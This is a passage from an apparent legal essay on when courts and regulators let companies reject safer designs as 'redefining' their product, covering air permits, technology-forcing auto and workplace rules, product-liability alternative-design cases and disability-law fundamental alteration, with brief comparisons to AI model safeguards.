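Two decisions in 2009 went against the permitting authorities. One concerned Desert Rock, a $3 billion coal plant that Sithe Global had proposed on the Navajo Reservation in New Mexico. EPA's regional office issued the permit and declined to consider gasification, which it regarded as redefining the source. The Environmental Appeals Board found that the office had abused its discretion, according to Power Magazine's *Federal Appeals Board Remands Desert Rock Air Permit to EPA*. The board sent back the whole permit because reconsidering gasification could affect the rest of the analysis.

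The opponents of Desert Rock won only a new analysis. The Board did not order Sithe to build a gasification plant, and the regional office could still reject the technology if it gave adequate reasons. But the decision shows that an authority cannot reject an option just by calling it a redefinition. Gasification was also harder to dismiss than distant coal had been in Illinois, because the plant would still make electricity from coal.

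In the other case, a company had itself proposed a gasification plant, Cash Creek in Kentucky. Kentucky's air quality agency said that switching to natural gas would redefine the source. Lisa Jackson, then the head of EPA, disagreed in December 2009 and required the state to consider natural gas (Troutman Energy Report, *EPA Requires IGCC Plant to Consider Fuel Switching to Natural Gas*, 2009). EPA wanted the comparison because natural gas might pollute less than the gas made from coal.

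Although one can defend Jackson's order by saying that natural gas was only a change of fuel, since Cash Creek would burn a gas in its turbines either way, the change would make the equipment for turning coal into gas superfluous. That equipment is a much larger part of a plant than a conveyor belt. If the test were simply how much of the design would have to change, Cash Creek would have had a better redefinition argument than Prairie State.

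The two orders are also awkward to combine. Desert Rock's opponents wanted a coal plant to consider gasification, and Jackson wanted a gasification plant to consider natural gas, so together the orders seem to lead from a coal plant to a gas plant in two steps. Yet EPA's 1990 draft manual gives the example of a company planning a coal-fired generator, which the agency had not required to consider a gas turbine. Applying the test only to the plant in the application resolves this conflict. Gasification may be close to one company's proposal, and natural gas may be close to another's, without a coal company having to consider natural gas.

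### Solar panels and sawmill waste

In the Environmental Appeals Board's *In re La Paloma Energy Center* (2014), the Sierra Club challenged the permit for a gas-fired plant in Texas. It argued, among other things, that EPA's regional office should have considered adding solar technology, which the office had concluded would redefine the source. The Sierra Club had to show that this conclusion was an abuse of discretion. The Board denied review, so the permit stood.

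The request in *La Paloma* was for an addition to the plant, and the company could have kept its turbines. An addition less obviously defeats a plant's purpose than a replacement does. An authority that took the hard look seriously would have to ask practical questions, such as whether the site had enough room and whether the plant could still deliver power when its customers needed it.

Sierra Pacific, a lumber company, had a stronger claim in the Ninth Circuit's *Helping Hand Tools v. USEPA* (2016). It planned to generate heat and power at its mill by burning its own wood waste, and the challengers wanted EPA to consider solar power or more natural gas. The court found that EPA had taken the required hard look at the design and could reasonably conclude that either alternative would disrupt a key purpose of the project, which was to burn the company's own waste.

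The fuel was part of the problem Sierra Pacific wanted to solve. If the company had burned gas, it would still have had wood waste to get rid of. But a coal company that burns gas instead can leave the coal in the ground. This may be why the environmental lawyer Jaffe (2016), in *A Lumber Mill Biomass CoGen Need Not Consider Other Fuels*, thought that the decision gave some protection to biomass plants but none to other kinds of facility.

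### Greenhouse gases and the Supreme Court

Jaffe traces the worry about redefinition to when EPA began considering how to apply BACT to greenhouse gases. Companies feared that the best available control for a coal plant would be natural gas. Sulphur dioxide had raised this worry less, because a coal plant can remove most of it with a scrubber. Carbon dioxide is much harder to remove from exhaust gas, so switching fuels is one of the most obvious ways to reduce it.

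In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), Justice Scalia's opinion for the Supreme Court held that EPA could not require a plant to get a permit solely because of its potential greenhouse gas emissions. But if a plant already needed a permit because of other pollutants, the permitting authority could also require best available control technology (BACT) for its greenhouse gases. According to the National Law Review's summary of the limits the opinion described, an authority cannot use BACT to order a "fundamental redesign" of a facility, can require controls only for pollutants that the facility itself emits, and should not demand every conceivable change.

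Companies can now cite the Supreme Court to show that the doctrine exists, but the decision is less helpful on the doctrine's limits. The Court was not deciding whether a particular control would redesign a particular plant, and it gave no test for when a redesign is fundamental, so the hard look is still necessary.

EPA's 1990 manual described the limit as the agency's usual practice and said that states could carry out a broader analysis, but the Court treated it as a limit on what BACT can be used to order. A state might still study a cleaner design without ordering it, or require it under its own law, but its legal case would be weak if it relied on BACT alone to turn a coal plant into a gas plant.

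### The separate duty to consider alternatives

Another provision of the Clean Air Act lets opponents propose a different plant. Before issuing a permit, the authority must hold a public hearing and consider alternatives that interested people suggest. Posner cited this provision in support of the doctrine, reasoning that if BACT already covered every possible redesign, the separate duty to consider alternatives would add little. He noted that the Sierra Club had not relied on the provision.

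This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't settle when a control should count as redefining the source. Congress may have wanted some overlap, and even a very broad reading of BACT would leave other alternatives, such as a different site or no plant at all.

The alternatives provision also gives opponents less than BACT does, because the provision does not require the maximum achievable reduction. Someone has to raise an alternative, and the authority has to consider it but does not have to choose the cleanest one. Moving an option from BACT to alternatives therefore relieves the company of its burden of proof, even though the option can still be discussed.

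### Whether the doctrine goes too far

Critics of the doctrine can point out that the statute refers to "production processes" and "clean fuels", both of which a company chooses when it designs a plant. If the company can describe those choices as its purpose, it can exempt itself from much of what the authority is supposed to consider. Even Posner accepted that "clean fuels" must require some plants to consider changing fuel.

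Critics can also answer his worry about endless options. The Sierra Club wanted the authority to consider distant coal, not to order the company to burn it. An authority can already reject options that are too expensive as part of the BACT analysis, and it could dismiss a dam on the Mississippi in a sentence. If it analyzed more realistic options, the public would at least learn how much pollution the company could avoid and at what price, which the redefinition doctrine prevents.

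The reply is that consideration takes time, and every option that an authority omits or treats too briefly gives opponents a reason to appeal. Desert Rock, which Sithe first proposed in 2004, faced further delay in 2009 because of one omitted technology. Without some limit, a permit office reviewing a single application would also in effect choose between coal, gas and nuclear power, and other offices would make the same choice for other plants. An air permit office is poorly placed to decide how a region should get its electricity because it has neither the mandate nor the expertise to weigh fuel security or grid reliability across the whole system.

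That is a good argument for having a limit, but not for letting the applicant decide where it falls. The *Desert Rock* decision is better because the authority there could exclude an option only if it gave adequate reasons. *Prairie State* is harder to defend. Nobody was asking for a different kind of power plant, and the objection to distant coal was largely about the trouble and expense of delivering it. The authority could have considered that coal as an option and let the company show that the railway and the freight made it unreasonable. The company might well have kept its conveyor belt, but its opponents could have checked its figures.

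## Rules that require technology not yet in use

Unlike the best available control technology (BACT) standard, a technology-forcing rule can require a company to use a control that is still in development. American courts have mostly accepted that agencies may regulate this way, but have sometimes found an agency's evidence too weak.

### Airbags and the test dummy

In July 1969 the agency now called the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets American car safety standards, announced that airbags were nearly ready and that it wanted them in new cars by January 1972. After several postponements, its rule, Standard 208, required cars built from August 1975 to protect all occupants without their having to do anything. Standard 208 set injury limits, which NHTSA would check in crash tests with dummies. The rule did not mention airbags, but the car makers said nothing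 else could meet the limits.

Chrysler, Ford and others sued, arguing that NHTSA could require only devices that were ready to install. Judge Peck rejected this argument in the Sixth Circuit's *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972). The statute required standards to be "practicable", and a House committee had explained that NHTSA should consider whether industry had the technological ability to reach the goal. Peck reasoned that NHTSA would not need to consider this ability if the devices already had to exist. The committee had also rejected an industry proposal to tie the pace of the standards to that of the companies' innovation.

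Under the court's ruling, NHTSA could not demand "the impossible" or put a manufacturer out of business, but it could set a standard that companies would meet only by spending more on safety research than they wanted to. If the devices were not ready as the deadline approached, the companies could ask for more time. The companies' own publicity also weakened their case. General Motors had announced plans to make passive protection standard equipment on its 1975 cars, and Ford had just delivered the first of 200 airbag-equipped cars to an insurance company.

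The car makers still won a long delay, because the specifications for the test dummy were too loose. The statute required standards to be "objective", but the specifications allowed the dummy's neck to be either stiff or flexible. This changed the forces recorded in its head, so two dummies that met the specifications could give different results for the same car. NHTSA promised not to penalise a company for a failure caused by the dummy, but NHTSA itself would have decided which failures those were. The court held that NHTSA could require a company to invent a safety device, but not to invent the instrument for testing it at the same time. It ordered NHTSA to delay the requirement until a reasonable time after issuing proper specifications.

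Judge Miller dissented on this point because he thought the ruling would postpone a life-saving device indefinitely and that the statute did not require a finished test on the day a standard was announced. His worry about delay was reasonable. NHTSA later told Senator Warren Magnuson that the dummy had become its principal focus. In 1977, according to the newsletter Status Report, Transportation Secretary Brock Adams held new hearings because he was dissatisfied with his predecessor's decision to put off final action for another five to eight years. Problems with the dummy don't account for all of that delay, but the measurement objection helped the car makers far more than the claim that airbags were not ready. Under the air permit rules, a company that raises the measurement objection gets a different kind of requirement, but in this case the requirement was suspended.

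Importers also raised a redefinition objection in the case. They said that a soft-top convertible could never pass the rollover test, in which the dummy had to stay entirely inside the car. The court sent this part of the rule back to NHTSA because the legislative history showed that Congress wanted people to be able to keep buying convertibles and sports cars. Since Congress had already decided to protect that type of car, the importers did not have to persuade the court that an open roof was essential to a convertible's purpose.

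### Predicting cleaner engines

The Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 required 1975 model passenger cars to emit at least 90 percent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) than the 1970 limits allowed. Congress knew that the industry might not meet this requirement and included what one senator called a "realistic escape hatch". EPA could suspend the limits for one year if a company had tried in good faith to meet them and showed that effective technology was not available. The suspension also had to be essential to the public interest, and EPA could not grant it if a National Academy of Sciences study or other information indicated that the technology was available. In May 1972, EPA refused applications for a suspension from International Harvester and the three largest American car makers.

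In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (D.C. Cir. 1973), the companies argued that technology was "available" only if it existed when they applied. Judge Leventhal disagreed, because engineers could keep improving a device during the two years before production. EPA could therefore predict what would be available, provided it showed that its method of prediction was reliable.

Car makers and their suppliers had tested 500 vehicles, and only one had met the emissions limits. None had been driven 50,000 miles, the distance over which a car had to stay within the limits. EPA therefore estimated later emissions by multiplying a car's emissions at 4,000 miles by a deterioration factor. Its average factor for Ford was 0.80, which implied that the cars would get cleaner with age. With that factor, a car that emitted 0.30 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles would be estimated at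 0.24 grams, within the limit of 0.41. The National Academy of Sciences used a factor of 2.5, which would put the same car at 0.75 grams. EPA never explained why Ford's cars would not deteriorate.

EPA's prediction for General Motors was even less reliable. The company had done little testing of the type of catalytic converter that EPA thought best, so EPA started with the emissions of General Motors cars without a converter and calculated what they would emit with one that had been tested mostly on Fords. Altogether, EPA's conclusion depended on one Ford, one Chrysler and one hypothetical General Motors car.

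Leventhal divided the burden of proof. The companies had to produce test results because they had them. Once those results showed failure, EPA had to give a reasoned defence of the method it used to override them.

He put this burden on EPA partly because wrongly refusing a suspension would do more harm than wrongly granting one. One more year at the 1974 limits would make little difference to the air, since those limits already cut hydrocarbons by 80 percent compared with uncontrolled cars. If EPA refused and the technology then failed, the agency would have to relax the limits at the last minute. By then Ford, which seemed to be ahead of General Motors, would have tooled up to build cleaner cars that drove worse than its competitors'. This is a serious problem for technology forcing in general, because companies can gain by falling behind if they expect the regulator to back down whenever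 one of them does.

The court gave EPA 60 days to reconsider. In April 1973 the agency granted the suspension but set interim limits, and most American cars of the 1975 model year still had catalytic converters. Even if the companies could not have met the full standard on time, they were able to improve greatly on the cars they were already selling.

Chief Judge Bazelon agreed with the result but doubted that judges should assess deterioration factors at all. He would have required EPA to open its methods to challenge, including some cross-examination, before it decided. That order seems better, since EPA had published its technical appendix more than two months after its decision.

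International Harvester also argued that redesigning its light trucks to meet the limits would make them unsuitable for hauling heavy loads. The trucks were geared for that work, which made their exhaust hotter. EPA replied that the company would have to change how its vehicles performed. The court excluded light trucks because Congress had meant the limits for passenger cars. It was much less sympathetic to this kind of argument about passenger cars. Leventhal remarked that the preferences of "hot rodders" did not outweigh clean air, and the court was inclined to accept that buyers might have fewer models and engines to choose from, provided the industry could still meet the general demand for new cars.

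### A diesel filter that did not last

By 1980 EPA had limited soot from diesel cars to 0.20 grams per mile, starting with the 1985 model year. It was relying on the trap-oxidizer, a filter that periodically burns off the soot it has caught. The most durable filter had lasted 12,800 miles, short of the required 50,000, and General Motors said it was "totally impossible" to specify when a successful system would exist.

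In the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U. S. Environmental Protection Agency* (1981), Judge Mikva upheld the limit. There is no scientific technique for working out when engineers will solve a design problem, he wrote, so a court that insisted on certainty would confine EPA to technology that already existed. He required EPA to do three things:

1. Answer any theoretical objections to the device.
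2. Identify the major steps needed to perfect it.
3. Give plausible reasons for believing that industry can complete each step in the time available.

EPA passed this test. Filtering soot and then burning it was sound in principle, and General Motors agreed with EPA that engineers still had to find a durable and efficient filter material, choose a way to burn the soot, and build a control to start the burning automatically. EPA's reasons for optimism included rapid progress over the previous 18 months, several materials that worked well at first, and General Motors' own statement that production for 1985 was possible. EPA did not have to solve the engineering problems itself or rebut every suggestion that something unspecified might go wrong.

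EPA had failed in court in 1973, although its evidence seems better in that case because one car had met the standard. The D.C. Circuit explained that in the earlier case EPA was reinterpreting tests that showed failure, shortly before companies had to commit to production. The diesel makers had four to five years, and if research went badly, EPA could relax the limit before anyone had built a factory to meet it. Even a durable filter that caught only 55 percent of the soot would bring most diesels into compliance, and relaxing the limit slightly would bring in the rest.

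"Plausible" is not a demanding standard. EPA's prediction proved too optimistic, and it later postponed the 0.20 limit to the 1987 models, but it could correct the mistake because it had allowed plenty of time. A company that wants to defeat such a rule needs something more specific than a list of unsolved problems. General Motors might have done better with a theoretical objection, such as evidence that no known material could survive repeated burning.

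### What is feasible in a workplace

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires standards on toxic materials to protect every worker's health "to the extent feasible". In *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), the cotton industry challenged limits on cotton dust, which causes the lung disease byssinosis. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had estimated that compliance would cost $656.5 million, and the industry argued that OSHA had to show that the benefits were reasonable in relation to the costs. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that it did not. The Court read "feasible" as "capable of being done" and concluded that Congress had placed workers' health above every other consideration except those that made protecting it unachievable.

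Infeasibility therefore matters a great deal under this statute, but a poor ratio of benefit to cost does not. OSHA had rejected a union's request for a limit of 100 micrograms per cubic metre because the industry lacked the technology to meet it. It set the limit at 200 for yarn making and 750 for weaving, partly because dust controls in weaving might not work even with massive spending. Companies had four years to install ventilation and other controls, and had to provide respirators in the meantime.

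The ruling also cast doubt on a defense employers used against individual citations. Since 1976, the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), which hears those disputes, had weighed costs against benefits when deciding whether a control was economically feasible. OSHRC's *Sun Ship Inc* (1982) compared that precedent with the Supreme Court's definition of feasibility, which ruled out such weighing for standards on toxic materials.

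"Capable of being done" does not specify who must be capable, and a modern factory may easily meet a limit that an old one cannot. The leading answer comes from *United Steelworkers of America v. Marshall*, the D.C. Circuit's August 1980 decision on lead in workplace air. OSHA had proposed a limit of 100 micrograms per cubic metre and then, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United Steelworkers of America, AFL-CIO-CLC v. Marshall* (1980), adopted 50. The court required OSHA to show a reasonable possibility that the typical firm in an industry could develop and install controls that would meet the limit in most of its operations. The rule could stand even if one outdated company or one difficult process could not meet the limit, although a company could still argue during enforcement that its own operations were an exception.

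The typical firm varies by industry, so OSHA has to assess feasibility separately for each one. The court upheld most of the lead standard but sent back the feasibility findings for some industries. Six of those industries also challenged OSHA's new findings, and the D.C. Circuit (1991) was still reviewing them more than ten years after the first ruling.

### When a legislature requires the impossible

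In 2007 California amended its handgun law to require microstamping, in which a pistol marks each cartridge as it fires so that police can trace a spent cartridge to the gun. The law required the marks in two places. It applied only to new models of semiautomatic pistol, so manufacturers could keep selling models already on the state's approved list.

The legislature provided that the requirement would begin once the state's Department of Justice certified that the technology was available to more than one manufacturer without patent restrictions. The department issued its certificate in May 2013. According to Midpage's *Nat. Shooting Sports Foundation, Inc* (2018), a case summary, the certificate did not address whether the technology worked.

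Two industry groups sued. According to NRA-ILA (2018), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, they argued that only a pistol's firing pin could stamp the required characters, so a second mark was impossible. They relied on a maxim in California's Civil Code that "the law never requires impossibilities". The state called the technology "emerging", and an appeal court ruled that the groups could try to prove their claim.

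The California Supreme Court reversed that decision in June 2018 in *National Shooting Sports Foundation, Inc. v. State*. Justice Liu wrote that courts can use the maxim to interpret a statute but not to invalidate one. Courthouse News quotes him as saying that impossibility can occasionally excuse noncompliance, but only where the court concludes that the legislature intended the excuse. No court decided whether dual microstamping was in fact impossible. The appeal court had assumed that it was, because the case had not reached the stage of hearing evidence.

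Larry Keane, the general counsel of one of the groups, told the Star Tribune that the court had misunderstood them, and that they had wanted to block enforcement until the technology made compliance possible, not to strike down the law. That remedy would have been more modest and had some merit, but it would have let manufacturers sell new pistols without microstamping until somebody invented a solution, and they would have had little reason to invent one. For that reason, the Legal Planet blog post *California Supreme Court Rejects Ploy to Limit the Legislature’s Authority to Enact* (2018) treats the decision as a defence of technology-forcing statutes.

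In 1972, the car makers could cite the word "practicable", which limited what NHTSA could require. The microstamping law had no comparable word, so the gun makers had to rely on a general maxim. The law was also a design standard. If it had required only that police be able to trace a cartridge, a manufacturer might have looked for another method when the second mark proved too difficult.

### Interlocks in cars

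While the airbag dispute continued, NHTSA let car makers use a simpler device. From August 1973 they could fit an interlock that stopped the engine from starting until the driver and any front-seat passengers had fastened their seat belts. The industry had suggested interlocks as an alternative to airbags. According to the record before the Sixth Circuit, only about 20 to 30 percent of people wore lap belts at the time, and no more than 5 percent wore both a lap belt and a shoulder harness.

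Most companies chose the interlock for their 1974 models. It was clearly feasible, since it was in millions of cars and did stop them from starting. Drivers hated it, not least because a bag of groceries on the passenger seat could immobilise the car. In October 1974 Congress prohibited NHTSA from requiring interlocks or warning buzzers that lasted more than eight seconds. The courts' feasibility tests would not have caught the problem of drivers' opposition, since they cover only whether a device can be built.

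Congress returned to the idea in the 2021 infrastructure law, under which NHTSA must require new passenger cars to have technology that detects an impaired driver and prevents or limits driving. NHTSA asked for public comment on possible technologies in January 2024 but did not issue a final rule by the November 2024 deadline.

This mandate is harder to meet than the seat-belt interlock was, because the interlock only had to detect whether a buckle was fastened. The new technology has to identify impairment accurately and passively, without asking the driver to blow into a tube. The eventual rule must also be practicable and objective, so NHTSA needs a repeatable test for impairment as well as a device. Even a very accurate device could cause the same trouble as the 1974 interlock. If drivers start their cars 100 million times a day and the device wrongly stops one start in 10,000, it keeps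 10,000 sober people from driving each day.

### Waivers

A rule that requires more than industry can currently do is easier to defend if it includes some relief for companies that fail to meet it. Leventhal argued in 1973 that a one-year suspension allowed Congress to be stricter about everything else, and he criticised EPA for treating the suspension as something to refuse if at all possible.

But relief for one company can be unfair to its competitors. International Harvester proposed suspending the 1975 limits for its vehicles alone. EPA pointed out that the company could then leave expensive catalytic equipment off its trucks, making them cheaper than its rivals' and probably better performing. The court avoided the problem by removing every manufacturer's light trucks from the rule.

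Under U.S. water pollution law, a factory can apply for a variance from EPA's national discharge limits if it is "fundamentally different" from the plants the agency considered when setting the limits. The difference must be in something other than cost. The factory must generally rely on information it gave EPA while the agency was writing the rule, which discourages companies from saving their objections for later. The substitute limit can be looser only as far as the difference justifies.

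The European Union's Industrial Emissions Directive gives cost a larger role. Plants must normally keep their emissions within the levels associated with the best available techniques. A permitting authority can allow higher emissions if meeting those levels would cost disproportionately more than the environmental benefit is worth, but only because of the plant's location, local environment or technical characteristics. An old factory might qualify because it has no room for new equipment, but should not qualify merely because it is short of money.

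| Kind of relief | What the company has to show | Does cost count? | What still applies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suspension of the 1975 car limits | Good faith, and that effective technology was not available | Only indirectly, through the public interest and the risk of a wrong decision | Interim limits, and the full standard a year later |
| US water variance | Its plant is fundamentally different from those EPA considered | Not as the difference itself | A substitute limit matched to the difference |
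| EU derogation | Disproportionate cost caused by location, local environment or technical characteristics | Yes | A looser limit, within maximums that the directive sets for some kinds of plant |

Only the suspension would help a company whose complaint is that nobody has invented the technology.

### Whether predicted costs come true

Many disputes about feasibility are really about price, and people who favour strict rules often say compliance turns out cheaper than predicted. In *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000) compared cost estimates from before 28 environmental and safety rules took effect with later assessments of their actual costs. The early estimates of total cost were too high for 14 rules and too low for only 3.

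Estimates of unit cost, such as the price of cutting a ton of pollution, were less one-sided. For ordinary EPA and OSHA rules they were often accurate, and when they were wrong they were about as likely to be too low as too high. The estimates were consistently too high only for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits, which let companies look for the cheapest method.

A rule's total cost can be lower than predicted even when the predicted unit cost was right. Suppose an agency expects 100 factories to install a $1 million device, but only 60 do, because some of the others had already cut their pollution and the rest ignored the rule. The total is $60 million instead of $100 million, though each device still cost $1 million. The rule probably also removes less pollution than the agency promised.

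The sample is small and includes only rules that someone had chosen to study afterwards. Most of the estimates came from regulators, so the comparison does not show how much companies exaggerate. Still, it is a reason to be careful with the claim that costs always turn out lower than estimated. A company that says it cannot afford a device is talking about the unit cost, and for ordinary rules the official estimates of unit cost were not consistently too high.

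## When a safer design counts as a different product

A regulator wanted the safeguard in the disputes over power plants and airbags, but when injured people sue a manufacturer under product liability law, they usually have to propose the safeguard themselves. The manufacturer often replies that the proposed design would be a different product. Companies that object to changing a product or service for disabled people have a similar defence in accessibility law, called fundamental alteration.

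### The reasonable alternative design

The best-known American test is section 2(b) of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, under which a design is defective if a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving out that alternative makes the product "not reasonably safe". The American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers and judges, published the Restatement in 1998 as a summary of the law. Because it isn't a statute, each state's courts decide whether to follow it.

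The alternative design doesn't have to have been on the market, or even considered by any manufacturer, if an expert can show that a company could practically have adopted it. This is a lower bar than in air pollution law, where a control generally isn't "available" until somebody sells it. But the alternative must also be reasonable, which depends on its cost, its effect on how well the product works and how long it lasts, and the choice it leaves consumers. A manufacturer can raise the redefinition objection when disputing whether the alternative is reasonable.

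An older test asked whether a product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Clune (2024), in *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations*, found that about half the states had eliminated or restricted this test in favour of weighing risk against utility. Henderson and Twerski, in *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design*, defend the requirement that claimants prove an alternative design as the majority position in American courts, but they are not neutral because they drafted section 2(b). A state can also weigh risk against utility without requiring this proof from every claimant.

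### A van, a vest and a loader

The microbus in the Fourth Circuit's *Dreisonstok v. Volkswagenwerk, A.G.* (1974) had its front seats close to the front, which made room for cargo or passengers but left little to absorb a crash. Terri Lee Dreisonstok severely injured her leg when the microbus hit a telephone pole. Her experts measured the space in front of her and the space in a 1966 mid-sized Ford, and concluded without running crash tests that she would have escaped injury in the Ford.

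The court ruled for Volkswagen because Dreisonstok's experts had compared the van with the wrong kind of vehicle. A convertible, for example, can't protect people in a rollover as well as a sedan does, and the law requires only that it be about as safe as other convertibles. Volkswagen had unrefuted evidence that its van had at least as much crash space as similar vehicles. Comparing only similar vehicles can miss dangers that a whole class needlessly shares. Dreisonstok might have done better if her experts had proposed a stronger front for the same van.

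In the Eighth Circuit case *Linegar v. Armour of America, Inc.* (1990), the safer design was already on sale. Jimmy Linegar, a Missouri state trooper, was wearing a bullet-resistant vest that left his sides exposed when a gunman shot him in 1985. The vest stopped all five bullets that hit it, but another entered below his armpit and killed him. A jury awarded his family $1.5 million because Armour could have sold the police a wrap-around vest.

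The appeals court reversed the verdict. The Highway Patrol had chosen how much coverage to buy. The vest it chose was cheaper, and troopers were more likely to wear it because it was cooler and easier to move in. It is also unclear whether the alternative would have saved Linegar, since another trooper testified that his own wrap-around vest left a four-inch gap under the arm.

Armour won largely because an informed buyer had accepted an obvious trade-off. Its case did not depend on redefinition, since a wrap-around vest is still a vest. The buyer's acceptance is a much weaker defense when the product endangers someone who had no say in the purchase, such as a company attacked by someone else's AI model.

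The Texas Supreme Court considered a case about a removable safeguard in 1995. Caterpillar sold an 18,000-pound front-end loader with a protective steel frame that owners could unbolt from around the driver's seat. A shipping company removed the frame so the loader could work between the decks of ships. Cipriano Shears was driving it in a dusty warehouse when another loader hit him from behind. Nobody disputed that the frame would have prevented his injuries.

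Shears' expert said that Caterpillar should have attached the frame permanently or added a hardware interlock so that the loader would not run without it. Caterpillar answered that some buyers needed to work in low spaces, and the expert suggested making loaders in several sizes. The court held that the loader was not defective, because Shears had not shown a safer design that could do all the same jobs.

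The court counted every job the loader could do as part of its function, so the loader's use in ships' holds determined the outcome of a case about a warehouse accident. The developer of a general-purpose AI model could similarly argue that a safeguard spoils one of the model's thousands of uses. The argument was fair in Caterpillar's case because its customers needed the low clearance and federal safety rules allowed them to remove the frame for it. An AI developer should have to identify a use of similar importance.

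Texas also has a statute, passed in 1993, that covers both objections. The claimant must prove that a safer alternative design existed, as the Fifth Circuit noted in a case about a lighter. Under the statute's definition, that design must have been economically and technologically feasible and must not substantially impair the product's utility.

### Two answers about cigarettes

Norma Rose smoked for more than 40 years and developed lung cancer. In *Adamo v Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp* (2008), the plaintiffs argued before the New York Court of Appeals that the manufacturers should have used less tar and nicotine. Judge Smith accepted that a jury could find light cigarettes safer. But he held that a cigarette's only function is to give the smoker pleasure, and the plaintiffs had not tried to prove that light cigarettes did this as well as regular ones. He compared the case to one about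 a flammable, quick-drying lacquer sealer whose water-based alternative took hours longer to dry. He also thought ruling for the plaintiffs would amount to a "judicial ban" on a legal product.

Judge Pigott dissented, objecting that the majority had made the plaintiffs prove that consumers would accept the safer cigarette. He would have ordered a new trial at which the companies could present evidence that consumers would not accept it.

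In *Evans v. Lorillard Tobacco Co* (2013), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court reached the opposite conclusion. Marie Evans began smoking Newports at 13 and died of lung cancer at 54. Her son's experts proposed a cigarette with no menthol, much less tar and too little nicotine to cause addiction. Lorillard replied that the risks of smoking "cannot be removed without fundamentally altering the nature of the product".

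Justice Gants agreed that the alternative to a cigarette has to be a cigarette. Likewise, a car is not a reasonable alternative to a motorcycle just because it is safer. But Gants rejected the idea that a cigarette has to be addictive to be a cigarette. Companies had sold very weak cigarettes for years, including several brands in the 1980s that contained less than 0.05 milligrams of nicotine, about a tenth of the addictive level. The remaining question was whether lowering the nicotine would interfere unduly with the product's cost or performance, which a jury usually decides.

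Lorillard then pointed out that addicted smokers would not buy a cigarette that failed to satisfy their addiction. Gants reasoned that accepting this as a defence would give a manufacturer more protection the more addictive its product was. He judged the alternative from the viewpoint of a "rational, informed consumer" whose choice was not substantially impaired by addiction. The court upheld $35 million in compensation but ordered a new trial on punitive damages because of errors in other parts of the case.

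Gants was right not to let a product's most harmful feature define its purpose. But Smith's worry about a ban also applies to the Massachusetts ruling. Gants said a jury may not condemn all cigarettes, yet he also held that Lorillard could not defend itself by showing that every ordinary cigarette had the same flaw. So a manufacturer of ordinary cigarettes might reasonably wonder what it can still sell in Massachusetts without risking liability.

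### How broadly a court describes the function

The five cases turn largely on what each court thought the product was for.

| Product | Proposed alternative | Function, as the court described it | Who won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microbus | A front end like an ordinary car's | Carry as much as possible in a cheap van that is easy to manoeuvre | Manufacturer |
| Police vest | A vest that wraps around the body | Stop bullets over the area the buyer chose to cover | Manufacturer |
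| Loader | A frame that has to stay on | Do every job the original could do, including in low spaces | Manufacturer |
| Cigarettes, New York | Less tar and nicotine | Please smokers as much as the original | Manufacturer |
| Cigarettes, Massachusetts | Less tar and nicotine, no menthol | Serve a rational consumer who is not addicted | Smoker's son |

The Ford would have been a fair comparison if the microbus's function had been only to carry people. New York's broad description of a cigarette still excludes any alternative that gives up something smokers like. A manufacturer can therefore win even with a very general description of its product's function, if the court requires the safer product to perform that function equally well.

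It also matters who decides. In all four cases the manufacturer won, the trial court had entered judgment for the injured person or their family, and appeal judges then decided the evidence was not good enough. The Massachusetts judges left the jury's view of the alternative in place. Product liability law has no formal equivalent of the hard look that a permitting authority must take at a plant's stated purpose, but a jury can do something similar when it hears how a company designed and sold its product.

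The Restatement allows for cases in which a narrow function rules out every alternative. One example is a toy gun that fires hard rubber pellets fast enough to injure children. Soft pellets would be safer, but if realism is essential to the toy, a gun with soft pellets is not a reasonable alternative. A court can still find the design "manifestly unreasonable" if the toy is extremely dangerous and has almost no social value, and the claimant then doesn't have to propose an alternative.

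### A golfer who needed a cart

Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, a business open to the public must make reasonable modifications for disabled people unless it can demonstrate that they would "fundamentally alter the nature" of what it offers. Casey Martin, a professional golfer with a circulatory disorder in his right leg, asked to use a cart, but the PGA Tour refused because its rules required players to walk.

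In *PGA Tour, Inc. v. Martin* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for Martin. Justice Stevens explained that a change could be fundamental in two ways. A change such as doubling the width of the hole might alter something so essential that it would be unacceptable even if it applied to every player. Or a smaller change might give the disabled player an advantage over the others. Stevens concluded that the essence of golf was making shots, not walking between them. The Tour argued that walking tired the players, but even with a cart, Martin was more tired than his competitors who walked.

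The Tour weakened its case by allowing carts on its senior tour and in the early stages of its qualifying tournament. A software company would face the same difficulty if it called a safeguard incompatible with its product while offering some customers a version that included it.

Justice Scalia dissented, arguing that the rules of a game are arbitrary and that courts cannot tell which are essential. He was right that nothing outside golf determines what golf is. But if the organiser could always decide which rules are essential, it could defeat the statute by declaring that all of them are. Stevens avoided this problem by considering the Tour's conduct as well as its statements.

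### Who assesses the claim and writes it down

No one tested the Tour's reasons until Martin sued, but two sets of technology rules require a written assessment even if no one sues.

Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires US federal agencies to buy, build and use software that disabled people can use. An agency can depart from the technical standards if following them would fundamentally alter the nature of the technology or impose an undue burden. The agency, not the vendor, decides whether this is the case, and the responsible official must explain in writing why and to what extent. The agency must still follow the standards as far as it can and give disabled people another way to get the information.

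The European Accessibility Act, which has applied since 28 June 2025, covers products such as computers and smartphones and services such as online shops and consumer banking. Under Article 14, a company need not meet an accessibility requirement to the extent that doing so would change the basic nature of its product or service. Disproportionate cost is a separate ground for exemption. The company makes the assessment itself, but it must document the assessment, keep the results for five years, tell the national authority that it is relying on the exception, and supply a copy on request. Very small businesses have lighter duties.

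Self-assessment is quick, but it lets the company judge its own claim, and an authority with few staff may never check the result. The American arrangement is better in this respect, although an agency that badly wants a product also has a reason to be lenient. Under both arrangements, the record makes it harder to invent a purpose later. In product liability, by contrast, a company may not have to say what its product is for until somebody has been hurt.

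### Suits over chatbots

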